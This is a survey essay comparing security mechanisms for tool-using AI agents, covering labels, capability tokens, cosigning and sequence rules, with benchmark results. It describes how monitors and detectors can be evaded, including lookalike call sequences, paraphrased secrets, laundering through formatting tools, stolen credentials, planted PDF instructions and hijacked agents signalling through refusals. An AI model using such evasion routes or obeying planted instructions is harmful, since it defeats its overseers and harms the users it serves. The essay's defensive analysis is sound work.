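*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) studies how agents behave when a monitor enforces a procedure. Its rules use temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. For example, G(search → F cite) means that the agent must eventually follow every search with a citation. Before a call runs, the monitor checks the rules it can already decide. It leaves the others, such as the citation rule, until the run is over. It then gives the run a compliance score from 0 to 1, based on the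 weights of the rules the agent kept.

They tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure with simple arithmetic tools and compared two ways of responding to a violation. Under "block-and-warn", the monitor refuses the call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. Under "soft-block", the monitor ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

Block-and-warn raised the average compliance score for five of the seven models and lowered it for two strong ones. With block-and-warn, Gemma-4-31B rose from 0.789 to 0.961 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 0.596 to 0.867. Soft-block lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score to 0.530 because it ended the run, leaving the model no chance to recover. The paper says soft-block was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but its table shows this for only three.

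Block-and-warn can help an honest agent that has made a mistake, but it gives no protection against a hijacked one, which could order the same payment again. The study included no attackers. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping an agent mid-transaction can cause harm. If an agent cancels a flight and the monitor then blocks the replacement booking, the customer has no flight.

The compliance score can also serve as a reward in training. After Qwen3-4B was trained on it together with rewards for correct answers and for matching a reference run, its average compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. This training makes mistakes less common, but guaranteeing compliance still requires an enforcement point.

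### Learning what normal runs look like

A company could record ordinary runs and flag those that look different, instead of writing rules. Forrest and colleagues tried this in 1996 with Unix programs. They recorded short sequences of the system calls (requests to the operating system) that programs made during normal use. Sequences that didn't appear in that record could then indicate a break-in.

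In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested learned detectors on recorded agent runs and reported the results as AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen run with an attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without an attack. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

A detector that used the order of the calls, the tool names, a number derived from a hash of the arguments, and the length of each result scored 0.640. The same kind of detector scored 0.891 when it used the meaning of the arguments and results, and the best method scored 0.975. Most attacks in the data changed the content of the calls but not their structure, as the invoice attack does.

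The detector without content scored 0.640 when training and testing used different tasks, but 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in both, because it had partly learned to recognise the tasks. Eight models produced the honest runs, but all the attacked runs targeted one model, so learning that model's habits could still inflate a detector's score.

False alarms are a serious problem if the detector is supposed to block calls, because each one interrupts an honest run. Zavrak cites an earlier study whose detector wrongly flagged 66.7% of honest runs. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of agents, lets the user set the alarm threshold, but a setting that catches more anomalies can also produce more false alarms. *TraceAegis* (2025) compares runs with learned templates. Zavrak reports that it achieves an F1 score above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario.

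Sequences that resemble normal ones can escape such detectors. Zavrak's detector also examines a run only after it finishes, so it can help an investigator but can't stop the payment.

### Different routes to the same goal

An agent can often do a job correctly in several ways. The invoice rule above requires it to read the mailbox before it checks the balance, so the gateway would refuse a balance check at the start, although that would be harmless. The author could let the two steps happen in any order:

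```
(read_email+ || get_balance) . send_money
```

The people who write these rules won't foresee every case. In Elkoussy and Perez's test without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Agents sometimes made calls in parallel when the procedure required them in sequence. That would be harmless for two independent searches, but not for a payment and the check that should come before it.

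Rules that a model writes in advance can also fail to match the data. One of Sapien's policies used the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, 11 of the 20 runs in which Sapien refused a call failed, often because the refused call was the only way to do the task. The agents recovered more easily on Toolathlon, where they got past 84% of refusals within one retry.

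People who know the job can write better rules, but Elkoussy and Perez note that this takes experts' time and that their study doesn't examine the mistakes these experts make. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's written policy into Agent-C rules. In ordinary tasks with Qwen3-8B, the generated rules gave the same results as the handwritten ones, but the researchers didn't report testing the generated rules against dishonest users.

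A personal assistant may have no written policy to translate, and the user's request may be too vague to replace one. If the user says "reply to Bob" and the mailbox contains messages from two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either, even if one is the attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest a later version could detect the ambiguity and ask the user which Bob they meant before writing the policy.

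## The four models on the same hard cases

In the invoice example, the outcome depended entirely on where one account number came from. Other harms depend on the meaning of a text, a stolen key or the order of two calls, and a mechanism that works well against one may do nothing against another.

### A secret in other words

Suppose an agent has read a confidential memo stating the highest price its company would pay a supplier. The user then asks the agent to email the supplier about delivery dates, and the agent has permission to send that email. Following a planted instruction, it adds that the company could pay somewhat more than last year's price. The email repeats no wording from the memo.

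Labels prevent this leak if somebody has marked the memo as confidential. In the simple planner built by Costa and colleagues, the email takes on the label of everything the model has read, so rewording the memo doesn't remove its label. The host refuses to send the email because the supplier isn't among the memo's permitted readers. It would also refuse an email that mentioned only delivery dates, because that email would carry the same label (label explosion).

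*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) tests ARM on a similar problem. ARM is a monitor between agent and tools that combines a capability token, a graph of where data came from and a hash-chained log. In one scripted scenario, an untrusted email asks for a transfer of 50,000 dollars. The agent turns it into a summary with a formatting tool and tries to send the summary to the finance department. A simpler check, which tested only whether the text had appeared in an earlier tool result, let the summary through. ARM traced the summary back to the untrusted email and blocked it. The scenario concerns trust rather than secrecy, but in both cases the monitor must track text after a tool has rewritten it.

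A capability token for emailing the supplier allows this call whatever the message contains, so it doesn't stop the leak. Chen's token for one exact action would help only if whoever approved the email noticed the hint. A cosigned record can later prove what the agent sent, provided someone kept the text, but it doesn't mark the email as a leak.

A sequence rule prevents the leak if it bans all outside email once the agent has opened a confidential file. This is a cruder version of the label's restriction. A more permissive rule would have to depend on the email's text. Sapien can use a language model to check the text, but an attacker may fool that model.

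### A copied credential

Now suppose a thief copies the credential an agent uses to reach the company's file store, and uses it from another computer.

Labels can stop the agent from sending out a credential marked as secret, but they can't restrict what another program does with a credential it already has, because that program's calls don't pass through the host.

A thief can use a stolen bearer token until it expires or someone revokes it. A token that requires proof of possession prevents this, unless the thief also copied the private key. AGENTCAP's gateway checks which agent is presenting a token, and each token is tied to one session. In two small scenarios, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

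Cosigning prevents the misuse if the file store checks the agent's signature before acting and the thief doesn't have the signing key. If both sides sign only afterwards, the file store has already acted, and someone would have to notice that the call's record is incomplete. A thief with the signing key is a worse problem. They can forge any number of receipts while the key remains valid, xkumakichi warns, and those receipts would make the agent look responsible.

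The thief's calls don't pass through the host, so a sequence rule enforced there can't block them. A gateway in front of the file store receives the calls, but it will allow any sequence it would allow from the agent. The company can still discover the theft by comparing the file store's list of calls with the host's log, since the thief's calls appear only in the file store's list.

### A tool that misreports

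Suppose a backup tool falsely reports that it has stored a file. A label records how far the company trusts the tool, not whether a particular report is true, so if the tool is trusted, the false report is trusted too.

A capability token also doesn't detect the lie, because the gateway checks the request, not what the tool did with it. But tokens can limit a tool that tries to do more than it was asked to. If a payment tool must itself present a token for 1,200 euros to the bank, it can't send 12,000. This works only if the services behind the tool also check tokens, a condition set out in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026).

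Cosigning preserves the false report under the tool's signature. If someone later finds the backup missing, the tool's owner can't plausibly deny having reported success, but the signature alone doesn't show that the report was false. An XAIP receipt is weaker evidence, because the tool doesn't sign it. It also gives the tool's name but not its provider or version, so two tools with the same name look identical in it, as xkumakichi notes.

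ARM stores a hash of each tool's schema the first time the agent uses the tool, and refuses later calls if the schema has changed. That catches some replaced tools, but not one that keeps its schema and behaves differently.

A sequence record would list the failed backup as a success. A rule can help by requiring the agent to make an independent check before it continues, such as fetching the file from the storage service and comparing its hash with the original's. This assumes that the storage service can be trusted.

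There is little evidence on dishonest tools, and Tiffany and colleagues assume that tools behave as documented.

### An export followed by a deletion

Suppose an agent that tidies customer records has permission to export them and to delete old ones. It exports all the records to an outside storage account and then deletes the originals. The company permitted each call, but now somebody else has the only copy.

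Labels prevent the export if the account's owner isn't a permitted reader. They can also prevent the deletion if deletions require a trusted context and the agent has read outside text. Neither check helps if the account is on the approved list and the agent made the mistake by itself. Tiffany and colleagues object that label systems approve any action free of untrusted influence, even a harmful one.

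If an agent holds valid tokens for both exporting and deleting, checking each token separately misses the combination. AGENTCAP lets a policy forbid an agent from holding certain permissions together, and in a small test it blocked both forbidden combinations. But forbidding export and delete together would also block a legitimate archiving job, which needs to export data and then delete it.

Such rules can conflict. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao examined a policy for a customer-service agent under which no agent could ever obtain permission for `delete_customer`, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded. They found the mistake with a program that analyses a policy before deployment.

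A sequence rule can deal with the order directly, for example by permitting the deletion only after an export to the company's own archive and a successful check of the copy. Whoever writes the rule has to foresee the danger, and the gateway has to recognise that the calls belong together. A rule that starts afresh with every run will miss the sequence if the agent exports on Monday and deletes on Tuesday, or if two agents make one call each. The customer-service tests by Kamath and colleagues support the claim that such rules can be enforced, but not the assumption that rule writers will foresee every danger.

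Cosigned records reveal the loss later, and an agent-toolprint record can point to the earlier record it follows from. A company could also require the archive's signed receipt before any deletion, which would prevent the deletion if the archive had no copy. *Cryptographic Attestation of Tool Responses for Gating Autonomous Agent Actions* describes this kind of gate.

### Too much authority for a sub-agent

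Finally, suppose an office agent asks a research agent to summarise three files and gives it access to the whole shared drive.

A chain of capability tokens guarantees that the research agent gets no more authority than the office agent had, but not that it gets only what it needs, because a full copy of the office agent's permissions also satisfies C(child) ⊆ C(parent). A person or program must choose the narrower set. CapScope's tests showed how much dividing permissions carefully can reduce successful attacks.

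The token format must also support that set. In AGENTCAP, a delegated token keeps its parent's action and resource, and only the budget, lifetime and remaining depth can shrink. An office agent with a token for the whole drive therefore can't derive one for three files, so the policy engine would have to issue a separate token. Niyikiza's draft, by contrast, lets the holder narrow the arguments.

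Labels don't limit what the research agent may open, but they can stop it from sending the contents outside if the labels travel with the data between the agents. An XAIP receipt can show which agent delegated the work, but not how much authority it handed over. A sequence record shows excess authority only when the research agent uses it, for example by opening a fourth file. A rule that names the three files would prevent that, but writing it takes the same knowledge as issuing a narrow token.

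### The verdicts side by side

An asterisk marks a verdict based on argument alone. The other verdicts are based on at least one test of the same mechanism, usually a small one run by the mechanism's designers.

| Case | Labels | Capability tokens | Cosigning | Sequence records and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret is paraphrased | Prevent it, if someone marked the source as secret | Miss it* | Misses it, but can prove what the agent sent* | Miss it, unless a rule bans all outside email after the secret |
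| Another program uses a copied credential | Miss it* | Prevent it, if the thief lacks the bound key | Prevents it if the tool checks signatures first, otherwise exposes it later* | Expose it later, if someone compares the logs* |
| A tool misreports | Miss it* | Miss it, but can limit a tool that does too much* | Exposes it later, if other evidence contradicts the tool* | Miss it, unless a rule requires an independent check* |
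| Data is exported, then deleted | Prevent it only if the destination or the context breaks a policy* | Miss it, unless the policy forbids the combination | Exposes it later* | Prevent it, if the author foresaw the combination |
| A sub-agent has too much authority | Miss the excess, but may stop a leak* | Prevent more authority than the parent's, but not more than the task needs | Exposes who delegated, but not how much* | Expose the excess once the sub-agent uses it* |

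### What each model asks of the parties

The four mechanisms also differ in who has to cooperate.

| | Who changes software | State to keep | Who writes the policy | If a party doesn't take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | The host, and ideally the tools | Labels on the context and on saved data | Whoever labels the sources and sets each tool's conditions | The host has to guess the label or assume the worst |
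| Capability tokens | The issuer, the host and the tool or its gateway | Keys, used identifiers, revocations and running budgets | The issuer, and any agent that delegates | A tool that still accepts an ordinary key offers a way around the token |
| Cosigning | Both signing parties | Keys, records and the original data | Whoever decides which signatures to require | The record is incomplete, or has only one signature |
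| Sequence rules | The host or a gateway | The run's progress and any saved results | An expert, or a model working from the user's request | Calls that bypass the gateway go unchecked and unrecorded |

A company can start using labels or sequence rules on its own. ARM runs as a proxy for MCP calls and needs no changes to the model, the prompts or the tools, but someone still has to specify which tool results, or which fields in them, to trust. Sapien has to connect to the host when a request arrives, before each call and after each result. Agent-C requires more from the host, which needs some control over how the model generates its output because Kamath and colleagues interleave the checks with that process.

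Capability tokens and cosigning usually need cooperation from the tool's side. A company that issues tokens but leaves an old API key in the agent's settings gains little, because a hijacked agent can use the key instead. In Chen's design, the model never receives credentials for the payment service or the database, and the program that holds them acts only on valid tokens.

XAIP is easier to introduce because it doesn't need the tool owner's cooperation, but its receipts contain less information about the tool. The agent-toolprint library keeps no state, so whoever relies on a record must check whether someone has presented it before.

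A gateway's stored state matters most when the gateway restarts. It can still verify a token's signatures with the issuer's public key, but if it has lost its list of used identifiers, it may accept the same payment twice. A gateway that enforces sequence rules and restarts with an empty history may also permit a second payment, or refuse a legitimate one because it has no record that the agent checked the balance.

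Writing the policy probably takes more ongoing work than anything else. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change. By then the agent may have read untrusted text, so working out the new permissions from its context is unsafe. Clearing the context is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. Cosigning largely avoids this problem, because signing a call doesn't require anyone to decide whether the call is appropriate.

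### Which combinations add protection

Combining the mechanisms adds protection when each one checks a different fact. For the archiving job, a token could limit exports to the company's archive and deletions to one folder. Labels could keep the customers' data out of emails and web requests. A sequence rule could require a successful check of the copy before each deletion. The archive's signed receipt could settle a later dispute over whether it received the data.

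A token limits what the agent may do, while a label or a rule tied to earlier results limits how it uses that permission. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) combines both kinds of limit in a system called IntentCap, which issues a short-lived permission, called a lease, and specifies which source may fill each field of a tool call.

In IntentCap's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and create one issue in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs may supply text for the issue, but the repository's name must come from the user's request. If hidden text in a PDF names another repository, IntentCap refuses the call. A token that permitted issues in any repository would allow it. If creating an issue required a trusted context, a single label on the whole context would also block the issue the user requested.

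Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-related events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap wrongly accepted none. When they treated all sources as one trusted context, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. The difference shows that IntentCap refuses most of these events because it separates the sources. The researchers haven't yet measured how often attacks succeed against a complete agent, or tested attackers who adapt to the system.

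They also wrote seven multi-step workflows. Independent guards, with the state split between them, wrongly accepted five of the seven. The test is small, but it matters to anyone who plans to buy each layer from a different supplier. A guard that has recorded the export can't stop the deletion if another guard handles deletions and the two don't share records.

Signatures can also improve labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a host might treat signed documentation from a known maintainer less strictly than an anonymous web page. The signature proves where the text came from but not that it is safe to follow, so a policy still has to authorise the looser label.

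Other combinations mostly repeat a check. If a token takes the supplier's account from a payee list and a sequence rule checks the payment against the same list, a wrong entry defeats both. A label and a sequence rule that each block outside email after the agent reads a confidential file will stop the same emails. Two signatures from one company's servers give an outsider little more assurance than one. A repeated check can still catch a programming mistake if different people wrote the two versions, but it won't correct a wrong assumption that both share.

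### The case for and against layers

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for adding information-flow labels to least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Access control decides whether the agent may use a resource, but not where the data goes afterwards. The paper classes eleven real attacks as breaches of secure information flow, but lists excess privilege as a cause of only six of them in its table and a seventh in its text. This classification is an expert reading of past attacks, so it supports the argument but doesn't show how many attacks the two layers would have stopped.

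There is also a simple logical argument. Let T, L and R be the sets of calls that the token, the labels and the sequence rules permit. If a call has to pass all three, the permitted calls are

T ∩ L ∩ R

Adding another check cannot let more attacks through, provided the existing checks work as before. How much it helps depends on whether the checks fail on the same attacks. Suppose tokens and labels each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through, and an attacker will look for those.

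Chinaei compared two versions of ARM that differed only in how they tracked data. The version with the graph blocked all three attacks that the simpler one missed, so the graph can catch attacks that the other layers don't. But Chinaei designed each attack so that one feature of the graph would make the difference, and three scenarios can't show how often the graph would matter in practice.

The same intersection also removes legitimate calls. Three checks that each stop 5% of legitimate tasks will together stop between 5% and 15%, depending on how much they overlap. The unusable `delete_customer` permission shows that two sensible rules can together block more than either does alone. A company therefore has to test the combined policy on ordinary work, as well as each layer separately.

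The time a method adds depends on whether it uses a language model. Each of AGENTCAP's checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds. With Sapien, the long tasks in Toolathlon took 679 seconds on average, compared with 548 without a policy, mainly because a model had to write the policy first.

More layers also mean more code that must work correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels, and the code that propagates and enforces them, among the parts that must be trusted, and warns that the model itself may attack those parts. The Hugging Face incident shows the danger of relying on large shared services. The paper argues that such failures call for complete checks and small, purpose-built components rather than giving up on confinement.

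ARM suggests that a combined monitor can be fairly small. Chinaei reports about 910 lines of enforcement code, although the modules listed in the paper add up to about 1,260. ARM is a prototype for a single agent, and a product with delegation, revocation and labels for many tools would need more code.

Refusals can leak information. In an example from Chinaei, a hijacked agent tries to read a salary record and the monitor refuses. The refusal reveals that a protected record exists, and the agent can hint at this in an outside email. The refused call returned no data, so there is nothing to label. A host that checked only who may read the data would let the email through, but a host that refused all outside email from an untrusted context would stop it.

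ARM treats the next call after a refusal as suspect and blocks it. Chinaei acknowledges that this will also stop harmless calls. The published algorithm also seems to count the blocked call as a new refusal, so it would block the call after that too. Sapien instead explains its refusals to the agent. A company that used both would have to decide which refusals to explain. For example, it could tell the agent that a date is wrongly formatted, but return the same answer for a forbidden file as for one that doesn't exist.
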